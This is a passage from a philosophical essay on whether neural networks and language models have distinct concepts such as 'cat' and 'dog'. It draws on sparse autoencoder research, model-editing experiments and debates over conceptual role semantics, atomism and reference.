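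This is a problem if thoughts need recurring parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that they do. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains that, on the standard version of this view, a complex mental symbol has other symbols as literal parts, as a written sentence has words. Its content depends on the contents of those parts and how they are arranged. If the same symbol CAT occurs in FELIX IS A CAT and in CATS PURR, a thinker can combine the two thoughts and conclude that Felix purrs. If the symbol changed from one thought to the other, something else would have to connect the thoughts.

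Distributed patterns can have a structure of this kind without literal parts. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, proposed the tensor product, which multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in a vector for its role. Let "cat" be (1, 2) and "dog" be (3, 1), and let the roles of chaser and chased be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). For "the cat chases the dog", we multiply "cat" by the chaser role and "dog" by the chased role, then add the results:

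| | First role number | Second role number |
|---|---|---|
| First word number | 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3 | 1 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6 = −1 |
| Second word number | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 | 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1 |

Four units store 3, −1, 2 and 1, and no single unit represents the cat. But multiplying each row, (3, −1) and (2, 1), by the chaser role, (0.6, 0.8), recovers the cat's vector, (1, 2), since 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. "The dog chases the cat" would give four different numbers, from which we could recover the same two words in the opposite roles.

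We may be able to recover a word from a pattern even when the word isn't a separate part of the pattern. Being able to recover "cat" also doesn't show that the network uses it.

### One cause behind many answers

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a condition that does concern what a network uses. Budding introduces it with a network that correctly sorts photographs of cats and dogs. The network's behaviour may fit two rules equally well: that pointy ears mean a cat, and that slitted pupils do. According to Davies, a system that fits a rule has tacit knowledge of it only if a single state or mechanism inside the system is a common cause of all the steps the rule covers.

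Budding applies this to questions about the Eiffel Tower. A network could memorize a separate answer to each wording, in which case changing one answer would not affect the others. If all the answers have a common cause, changing that cause should change them all.

Davies also required that inputs with the same meaning share some property that sets off the common cause. He thought networks with distributed representations couldn't satisfy this, because of examples like coffee. Budding replies that the property need not be strictly identical, and that it is enough for the network to map inputs with similar meanings to nearby places in its space and then process them in the same way.

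Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on the language model GPT-J. They edited the connections in one of the model's middle layers so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then mostly gave the new location when they reworded the question, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Another team later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so a successful edit in one place doesn't show that the model stores the fact there.

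Distance alone can't determine whether two patterns belong to the same concept, because the patterns for "cat" and "dog" are also close together. The patterns for "cat" in "the cat slept on the sofa" and "cat" in a veterinary report may even be further apart than the patterns for "cat" and "dog" in two otherwise identical sentences. Budding's proposal therefore depends on the common cause.

The experiment also concerns only one fact, and a concept takes part in many. Moving the tower to Rome shouldn't change its height. In Meng and colleagues' account, the tower's name works as a key that retrieves stored properties, and this key is a better candidate for the concept than any one property. For cats, the equivalent would be a state that affects the model's answers about purring, kittens and whiskers, however the questions are worded.

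### More features than dimensions

To look for such states, researchers have to deal with superposition, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two numbers can represent three topics, for example, if each topic has its own direction:

- cats: (1, 0)
- teapots: (−0.5, 0.87)
- violins: (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect a topic, we multiply the network's state by that topic's direction, number by number, add up the results and count a negative total as 0. The state (1, 0) gives 1 for cats and 0 for teapots and violins. If a text is about cats and teapots, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for cats, 0.5 for teapots and 0 for violins. But the directions of all three topics add up to (0, 0), the same state as when no topic is present. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at a time.

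A sparse auto-encoder tries to recover the separate features. It works as follows:

1. Input. Researchers run text through a language model and record a vector x at one layer.
2. Wide hidden layer. Each of the auto-encoder's many hidden units computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x and turns itself off if the result is too low. The units that stay on have various strengths.
3. Reconstruction. Each unit has its own direction in the model's space. Multiplying these directions by the units' strengths and adding them up gives an estimate, x̂, of the original vector.
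4. Sparsity penalty. Training adjusts the weights and directions to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λS as small as possible. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, S measures how much the units are active, and λ sets how much that activity counts.

Without the penalty, more than one set of strengths would fit, even if we knew the right directions. Strengths of 1 for cats and 0 for the other topics give (1, 0), but so do strengths of 2 for cats and 1 for each of the others. A penalty on the sum of the strengths favours the first set, because its sum is 1 rather than 4. Some auto-encoders have no penalty and keep only the k strongest units.

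Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary and interpret each unit by looking at the texts that activate it. They have to choose the number of units and the value of λ or k in advance.

### Larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries of different sizes contain the same units. They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 units, on the small language model GPT-2, and used two existing dictionaries for another model. They then added units from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A unit that improved the reconstruction held information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while a unit that made it worse repeated something already there.

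The 1,536-unit dictionary contained both new units and narrower versions of units in the 768-unit dictionary. One unit, for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Researchers call the division of a unit into narrower ones feature splitting. In earlier research, a unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, had split into separate units for letters, digits and encoded text.

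A related problem is absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a unit for words beginning with L that may stay off for "lion" because "lion" has its own unit. Likewise, a unit for animals might be active for every animal except cats.

Some units in larger dictionaries seem to combine simpler concepts. Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six units can describe a blue square using two units, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine units can have one for each combination, so it can describe the same object using only "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, even though its units are less basic.

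Leask and colleagues tested whether units were combinations of other units by training a second auto-encoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 units. The second auto-encoder had 2,304 units and described each direction with about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original unit from five candidates 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

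Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of sparse autoencoder gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task.

### New random seeds

The units depend on the random seed as well as the auto-encoder's size. Paulo and Belrose trained two auto-encoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, which determines the initial weights. They paired units across the two runs to maximize total similarity, once comparing the weights that activate each unit and once comparing the direction it adds. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For the small model Pythia 160M, the two runs shared 42% of 32,768 units. For Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of about 131,000. Some unshared units had clear interpretations, so a single run can miss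 interpretable features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) repeated the training 96 times on GPT-2, with 16,384 units each time. On average, units reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the researchers compared only directions, which is a looser test. Many units reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

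The units that hardly ever reappeared often corresponded to punctuation or word fragments, and removing them did little harm. Removing a quarter as many stable units did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. Together, though, the unstable units covered much the same part of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides this part differently, as two surveyors could map the same field with differently angled grids.

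Some of the instability comes from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared auto-encoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, 2% of the units had a close match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The reconstructions were already nearly as good after 5 million tokens, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that an auto-encoder has found reproducible features.

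### The case for real units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that these results are compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. Suppose every vector in a model is a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, and that the features occur in every combination. They prove that, under some technical conditions, no other list can describe all the vectors exactly using fewer directions per vector. A shorter list would need at least 2K directions for some vectors.

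The coloured shapes escape this theorem because no object is both red and blue, so the features don't occur in every combination. Cats escape it too, since nothing is a cat without being an animal. For families like this, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result. A large enough dictionary will have units that are active for the right things, but their directions aren't unique. If A is the direction for animals, C the direction for cats, and p and q their strengths, then for any λ of zero or more (λ is not the sparsity setting here),

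pA + qC = (p + λq)A + q(C − λA).

Both sides describe the same vector, and the units are active for the same texts, but the direction for "cat" is C on the left and C − λA on the right. So the model's activity doesn't determine how much of "animal" is in the direction for "cat".

Their theory also explains feature splitting. Suppose a model has features for pets, cats and dogs. If an auto-encoder has one unit for these features, it learns a unit for pets in general. With two units, it does best with "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so the general unit disappears. With three, it can learn a unit for each feature, so the general unit returns.

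Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-unit dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. A unit for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. This dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more units at a time, which suggests that too strict a limit on active units had caused the splitting. They haven't yet tested the theory on the internal layers of chatbots.

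The studies ask different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable:

| Source | What changed between runs | Units with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Random seed | 30% to 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Random seed | About 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Amount of data | 2%, rising to 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | Dictionary size | 69% to 73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Which data | 26% to 59% |

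### Bad tools or vague concepts?

These results could mean that the model has definite concepts and auto-encoders find them imperfectly. If so, different runs should agree more as researchers use more data and better settings. The results could also mean that the concepts are indeterminate. In that case, two dictionaries that fit the model equally well should still disagree somewhat, and researchers should be able to predict and change the model's answers just as successfully with either one.

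More data increases agreement between auto-encoders, and lost units return in larger dictionaries. Both findings favour the view that a network contains separate concepts. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training also increased agreement. But they found that larger dictionaries agreed less, and took this as a sign that auto-encoders diverge as they grow.

The number of shared units could rise even as the percentage falls, if larger dictionaries keep the common features and add many rare ones that are harder to learn. For example, their 30% of 131,072 units is about 39,000, while 42% of 32,768 is about 14,000, though these figures come from different models and so don't show a trend. Paulo and Belrose, and Peng and colleagues, both found that more common features tend to be more stable, so a unit for cats is more likely to be stable than one for an obscure breed.

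Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the units are the model's own, because every auto-encoder assumes that a vector is a sum of a few directions. Some features may not fit this assumption. The days of the week seem to form a circle in GPT-2, and there are many equally good ways to divide a circle. Gerasimov and colleagues cite research in which auto-encoders found plausible-looking features even in language models with random, untrained connections.

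Networks probably contain some separate concepts, but the units found also depend partly on the method. Much of the instability in those units seems to come from flaws in the method, especially for common features, but some would remain even with a perfect method. For example, no amount of data could determine how much of "animal" to include in the direction for "cat", because the model's activity is the same either way.

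### Vague edges

"Cat" and "dog" can be distinct despite this kind of indeterminacy. A model's patterns for cats may have no exact boundary, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but clear cases of cats and dogs can still be far apart.

For example, suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" are three perpendicular directions, so that a cat's pattern is (1, 1, 0) and a dog's is (1, 0, 1). A dictionary with all three units describes both patterns exactly, and so does one with only two units, "pet and cat" and "pet and dog". These two patterns give no reason to prefer either dictionary, but both dictionaries distinguish cats from dogs.

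A dictionary that gave both animals the same description would be making a mistake. It would reconstruct both patterns as the same vector, and if x and y are the two original patterns, its total squared error would then be at least

½‖x − y‖²,

which is 1 in this example. So dictionaries can disagree about the units without any loss of accuracy, but they can't merge cats and dogs without losing some.

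The usual test for matching units could fail to distinguish the two good dictionaries. "Pet and cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "cat", just enough for them to count as the same unit. "Pet and cat" and "pet and dog" have a similarity of only 0.5, so they would still count as different units.

However, the same argument about errors also separates coffee in a cup from coffee in a jar, since their patterns differ. It shows that a network distinguishes two things, but not whether it has a separate concept for each. For that, we need something like Davies's common cause. If changing one state altered what the model wrote about coffee in cups, jars and cafés, we would have a reason to count all those patterns as one concept, and we would have a reason to count cats and dogs as two if we could change the model's state for cats without changing its answers about dogs.

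## Which regularities belong to the concept, and which are only beliefs about cats?

A state that affects all of a model's answers about cats affects what the model writes about kittens and purring, and also about the price of cat food. Some of these answers seem to depend on what a cat is, and others on facts the model happened to learn. Block's example about tigers raises the same problem for people. Suppose Maya infers both "dangerous" and "animal" from "tiger", while Tom infers neither. Block asks whether their difference over "animal" is of a different kind from their difference over "dangerous".

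Tom could fail to draw the same inference for different reasons, so the failure alone doesn't show whether he has a different concept or only different beliefs. He may think tigers are machines, like the cats in Putnam's story. Maya could then correct him as she would about the danger, by getting him to examine some tigers. Or he may have learned "tiger" in a shop as the name of a striped rug. Facts about tigers wouldn't help then, and Maya would have to tell him what other people use the word for. Only the rug case looks like a difference in concept, and it would also explain why he doesn't infer "dangerous".

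### Two concepts with the same beliefs

Maya associates different things with "cat" and "dog", and that is enough to separate the two concepts in her head. Different associations aren't necessary, though. Putnam gives the example of someone who believes the same things about elms and beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine such a person pointing at an elm and saying, "This is a beech." We take her to have said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches, not elms. Putnam explains this partly by saying that she defers to experts, using "beech" for whatever they use it for.

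Block's example of two animals called "panda" supports the same point without relying on experts. He describes two mental files, each with the entries "furry", "found in Asia" and "not identical to the other animal called 'panda'". Swapping the files preserves their roles exactly, yet he had two concepts.

Block argues that having two files can differ from having a single file written out twice, even if nothing distinguishes the two. Suppose the person hears that one kind of panda is as big as a bear and the other is not much bigger than a cat. With two files, he can put one fact in each, whereas with only one he would have to believe that the same animal is both sizes.

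### The wrong mathematician

Beliefs that fit only one thing can also belong to a concept of something else. Mandelkern and Linzen adapt a case from Saul Kripke, in which a student called Luke reads one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete.

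Luke's text is about Peano and is false, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel and nobody else. If a word referred to whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and the text would be true. Lewis's rule that a thing need fit only most of a description doesn't help, since most of Luke's description fits Gödel.

The same can happen with "cat". Suppose a child has never seen a cat or a dog, and a prankster tells her that cats bark, fetch sticks and have puppies. Her beliefs distinguish "cat" from "bird" and "fish", but they fit dogs. When she says "Cats bark", she seems to be saying something false about cats, not something true about dogs. This judgment depends on her using the word as other people do. If she grew up calling every dog a cat and didn't care how anyone else used the word, we might decide that her word had come to mean *dog*.

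Fodor raised a related objection about mistakes. People sometimes take a coyote for a dog, so the role of DOG includes a step from seeing certain coyotes to thinking that a dog is near. Fodor asked what makes this a mistake rather than a correct use of a concept that covers dogs and some coyotes. Block notes that conceptual role semantics has this problem with inferences as well as with identification, since people make mistakes in both.

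In an example from Kripke, two people answer 5 when asked for 57 + 65. One means addition and has made a mistake, while the other is correct because by "+" she means a function that matches addition except for these two numbers, where its value is 5. Some philosophers distinguish the two by saying that the first person would correct herself. Others doubt that this is enough, because two people could be disposed to make the same corrections and still mean different functions. A third idea is to describe roles as they would be without errors, much as the laws of free fall leave out friction.

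Weak regularities make the problem harder because they have exceptions that aren't mistakes. A cat that never purrs is an exception to "cats purr", but calling it a cat is still correct, whereas calling a coyote a dog is a mistake. Both cases slightly weaken an association in a network's statistics, so the size of the association doesn't show which cases were errors.

### Giving some regularities more weight

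Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), insists that if drawing some inference is part of having a concept, there must be a principled reason why that inference counts, and a list of the favoured inferences doesn't provide one. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* replies that psychologists already have principled ways of choosing which inferences count, because their models of how people classify and reason use only a limited set of features for each concept. In some models, this set is a prototype, made up of the typical features of the category's members. Others include causal links between features, or assume that people think of an animal as having a hidden nature that causes its appearance.

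Choosing by frequency or by power to discriminate is simpler. Here are some invented figures for what Maya believes about cats, dogs and cheetahs, which also purr:

| Regularity | Cats | Dogs | Cheetahs | Odds for cat against dog | Odds for cat against cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an animal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Purrs | 90% | 1% | 90% | 90 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Fits on a lap | 95% | 30% | 1% | about 3 to 1 | 95 to 1 |
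| Dislikes Maya's uncle | 95% | 5% | 95% | 19 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Ranking regularities by frequency puts "animal" first. This agrees with most people's feeling about tigers, but "animal" doesn't help to separate cats from dogs. Ranking them by discriminating power puts purring first, but only when the alternative is a dog. To tell a cat from a cheetah, Maya would need to use size instead. If discriminating power decided what belongs to the concept, her concept of cats could change when she learned about cheetahs, even if she learned nothing new about cats. Both methods also rank her belief about her uncle highly, although it was our clearest case of collateral information.

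We could instead count how often Maya uses a regularity in her thinking, but that wouldn't exclude the one about the uncle either if he lived in her house.

Horwich used explanatory basicness to pick out a few regularities in the use of a word. This criterion deals better with cats' attitude to Maya's uncle. The psychological models include a version of it, in which a feature that many others depend on is more central than one that nothing depends on. In an example from *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content*, people think that feeding makes cats happy and that happiness makes them purr. Hardly anything about cats depends on their attitude to Maya's uncle, so the criterion excludes it.

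But feeding makes dogs happy too, and happiness makes them wag their tails. If we replace purring with wagging, the two diagrams are the same. Adding a hidden nature doesn't help much, because "whatever inside them causes their usual looks and habits" applies equally to both animals. We can tell the diagrams apart only by the purring and the wagging, which are only effects. Cats tend to share the features that explain a lot with other animals. Similarly, in the networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, the strongest modes marked the broadest categories.

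*Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* suggests there is probably no single formula for deciding whether a feature belongs to a concept. The answer depends on how the mind builds and uses its representations, which may include how often the feature has been useful and whether it bears on the task at hand. This reasonably answers the charge that any choice of features is arbitrary. But Maya may use different features of cats when choosing a sofa than when talking to a vet, which makes it harder to say that she has one concept throughout, or that she shares it with Tom.

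Fodor and Lepore also object that prototypes don't combine as concepts do. The prototypical pet fish lives in a bowl, but the prototypical pet and the prototypical fish don't. The reply is that compositionality requires only that concepts *can* combine without adding anything new, so people can still add their knowledge that pet fish live in bowls.

### Taking one away

Another way to weigh a regularity is to remove it and see what else changes. One problem is that, in the earlier calculation with a thousand weak clues, removing any one clue makes almost no difference. By this test none of them belongs to the concept, although together they are all that distinguishes it from other concepts.

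Overlapping clues cause a similar problem. Suppose Maya can identify a cat in the dark 90% of the time if she knows either that cats purr or that they rumble when someone strokes them, and 50% of the time if she knows neither. Removing one belief doesn't change her accuracy, since she still has the other, but removing both lowers it by 40 percentage points. We can divide the credit by averaging each belief's effect over the two orders of removal. Her accuracy drops by 40 points only when the second belief is removed, and each belief is second in one of the two orders, so each gets 20 points. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Both beliefs now have some weight, but we still need to decide how much weight makes a belief part of the concept.

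Researchers can try the removal test on a language model by editing it, as Meng and colleagues did when they moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Suppose they edit a model so that it says cats bark. What happens to its other answers matters more than whether the edit succeeds:

| What changes | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only the answer to the question the researchers edited | The model has a new stock answer |
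| Every wording of the question, and consequences such as cats waking the neighbours by barking | The model has a new belief about cats |
| "Cat" now goes with kennels and puppies, and no other word or state plays its old role | The model has lost its old concept of cats |
| "Cat" and "dog" change places, and the rest of what the model says about each animal stays the same | The words have changed, but the concepts haven't |

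The first row is easy to mistake for the second. If a model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome still recommends seeing it from a boat on the Seine, it hasn't fully changed its belief about where the tower is. So when an edit has only a very local effect, the edit may have failed, and the fact may still be important to the concept.

Researchers could distinguish the second row from the third by matching the edited model's words to the original model's, using each word's similarities to other words, as they would with two different networks. If the earlier formula for deciding between "cat" and "dog" gives equal weight to a hundred other words, the edited model's "cat" still matches the original "cat" as long as fewer than fifty of those words switch from being closer to "cat" to being closer to "dog", or the reverse. Teaching the model that cats bark might switch only "bark" and a few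 related words, so researchers using this test would classify the edit as a changed belief.

The cut-off at fifty, however, comes from the matching method, not from any discovery about concepts. A more serious objection is that a single discovery can change most of a concept's role without replacing the concept. If we found out that cats were robots, we would change our minds about their food, kittens and insides, but according to Putnam we would still be thinking about cats. The size of the effect measures how central a belief is, and Quine's web of belief already allowed some beliefs to be more central than others without drawing a line between meaning and fact.

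### Whatever anyone believes

Fodor's atomism gives a much simpler answer. On his view, having the concept DOG is just being able to think about dogs as such. The words "as such" are needed because, if dogs were Granny's favourite animals, someone could think about Granny's favourite animals without realising that they were dogs. For Fodor, having the concept doesn't depend on what a person knows about dogs or whether she can pick one out.

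An example in *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* shows how far this goes. Someone who has the concept of a watch may infer that a watch has a battery, or may hold the strangest beliefs about watches, and it is the same concept either way. Atomists commonly add that DOG refers to dogs because of a causal relation that carries information about dogs. (Even atomists usually make an exception for logical words like "and".)

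In Block's tiger example, this means neither "dangerous" nor "animal" belongs to the concept. Both are beliefs about tigers, so Maya and Tom can disagree about either one and still share the concept. Elms and beeches are no longer a problem, because they are different trees. Luke's mistake about Peano is no longer a problem either.

Weak regularities still matter on this view. Maya's thoughts about cats depend causally on cats partly because she knows about whiskers and purring, which help her notice when a cat is near. Tom may rely on different signs. If atomism is right, these signs connect each person's concept to cats without being part of the concept. This seems to me the best explanation of how people with such different beliefs about cats could share one concept.

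Atomism also has the problem about error, because coyotes, too, cause thoughts about dogs. Block says that every naturalistic theory of reference has this problem in some form. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" also have the same reference, so atomists distinguish such concepts by their form, as we distinguish two words by their spelling. But it is hard to say when symbols in two people's heads have the same form. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* reports a dilemma from the philosopher Murat Aydede. If form is a physical property, people who share a concept must be physically alike in a way that seems too demanding. If form depends on how a symbol relates to other symbols, holism returns, about form instead of content.

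### What holds two factors together?

The two-factor theory keeps both the role and the reference, so it can use one where the other fails. On this theory, Luke's "Peano" has a role that fits Gödel but refers to Peano. Many people use "arthritis" without knowing much about the disease. Block suggests that the causal chain behind a speaker's word might run through people who know more than she does, or that the theory might need a third, social factor. Either idea would also work for "elm" and "beech".

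Fodor and Lepore ask what joins the two factors of meaning, role and reference. If the factors are independent, why couldn't a sentence have the role of "Water is greenish" and be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block replies that conceptual role semantics doesn't specify which roles can go with which truth conditions, and that anyone who believes in both faces the same question, even if they don't treat them as factors of meaning.

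That defence is fair, but it doesn't answer the question. Block's 1986 paper partly answers it. If role and surroundings together fix the reference, as they do for "I", nobody could have the sentence about water and the number 3 unless their surroundings were very strange.

The panda files are a problem for this answer too. They are in the same head, in the same surroundings, and have the same entries, yet one is about the giant panda and the other about the lesser panda. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps which animal Block had heard about when he opened each file. If the history of each file explains it, then the role doesn't determine the reference, even given the general surroundings.

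### Do a language model's words refer?

If reference separates "cat" from "dog" whatever a thinker believes, it could do the same for language models, provided that their words refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's text message, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", with a trail that ants happen to leave in the sand in the shape of the same sentence. The trail isn't about anyone. Luke's sentence is false, and he doesn't know a lot about Peano, but it is still about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him.

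Mandelkern and Linzen then suppose that a model trains on the sentence Luke read and produces the same false claim. Skeptics say that the model has received only strings of characters, and that strings alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings have a history, which can give them a reference even if the model has no access to it, just as Luke doesn't know the history of the name.

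This leaves open whether a model belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking conversations are evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved it. They close with the example of Izzy, a man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text, and who gradually learns to write sensible messages. Most people would say he had joined our community and could refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person with a mind, so a skeptic can accept this about him and still deny it about a model.

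Their argument is about a model's words, but Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) address its internal states, which are closer to what we have been calling concepts. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they ask how vectors could be about things in the world without a person to interpret them. They review evidence that the structure of the vectors can match that of the world. For example, researchers used several language models' vectors to predict the coordinates of cities and countries more accurately than chance, and the predictions were better with larger models.

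A match like this doesn't make the vectors refer to the cities, because matches are too easy to find. Three coins in a row on a table match three cities on a straight railway line, but the coins aren't about the cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore also require a suitable causal connection and history.

The causal connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. A model's training text comes from people who have dealt with cats and uranium, so the model may be indirectly connected to them too. A state must also have a history that gave it the function of carrying information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on people's ratings of a model's answers can help give states this function. If the raters reward true answers about cats, for example, training will favour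 states that carry information about cats.

Pictures wouldn't be enough by themselves. A model that learned to predict complete recordings of what people see, hear and do would know far more than a text model about how cats look and move, but it too would have only recordings produced by people's contact with the world.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects this whole approach. He thinks that living organisms achieve contact with the world by encountering things that matter to them, and that language can only coordinate with such contact, not create it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a position in between. It holds that any reference a model has is derivative, because people's dealings with the world shape their language, and the language shapes the model's numbers.

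### The missing intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* makes the most direct argument against reference in language models. Its main argument is that meaning requires certain intentions and beliefs, and that models lack them.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, and everyone else can see that, so they take her to mean a cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. Her intention determined which kind of bat her sentence was about, even though her listeners understood it differently.

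They extend this from ambiguous words to all words. Any string of sounds could have meant something else, so a speaker has to connect it to the conventions of one language. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain, but in Canada it means footwear. The speaker's intention needn't be conscious or something she could put into words, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

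This affects the argument from history. Kripke, on whom Mandelkern and Linzen rely, thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a minimal intention of this kind, the sort a small child has, may be necessary, and they leave open whether models can have it.

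In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain reference without appealing to intentions. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the proposal, a system's term can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people share the name Muhammad. If a famous boxer was the main source, the name would refer to the boxer even when a model tells another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to giving each name a single reference, but it is weaker if the context of a conversation can help select the source.

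Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by contrasting how a person and a model answer a question. Asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita remembers where the places are and which train connects them. A model calculates which pieces of text are likely to come next and selects among them partly at random. Because its training rewarded it for predicting text, they argue, any beliefs it has would be about text, not neighbourhoods.

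This premise seems weaker than the first. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, someone has an implicit belief about a system if she has internal states that correspond to its parts and vary with their properties. The vectors for cities seem to vary with the cities' locations in roughly this way. Describing the model as a predictor of text doesn't show that it lacks such states, so researchers would have to look for them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that their argument requires a belief that "Paris" refers to Paris, and that information about where Paris is isn't yet that belief. That is true, but many people who use the word correctly have never consciously thought about what it refers to, so it is hard to say what a model would have to do to count as having the belief.

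They also explain why a model's sentences seem meaningful to us. We treat the sentences as if a competent speaker had written them, and often learn something true by doing so. A photocopy of a book has meaning because it preserves what the author wrote, but a photograph of the ants' trail has none because the trail had none to preserve. A model's sentences fall somewhere in between, because the model learns from meaningful sentences but usually produces new ones.

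The answer matters for the network Musil imagined, which learned from text full of falsehoods such as "Cats can fly". If history is enough for reference, that network's "cat" could still refer to cats, as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, and the network would be wrong about them. If reference needs intentions that the network lacks, its pattern for "cat" differs from its pattern for "dog" but isn't about any animal, and adding true sentences about purring to the text wouldn't change that.
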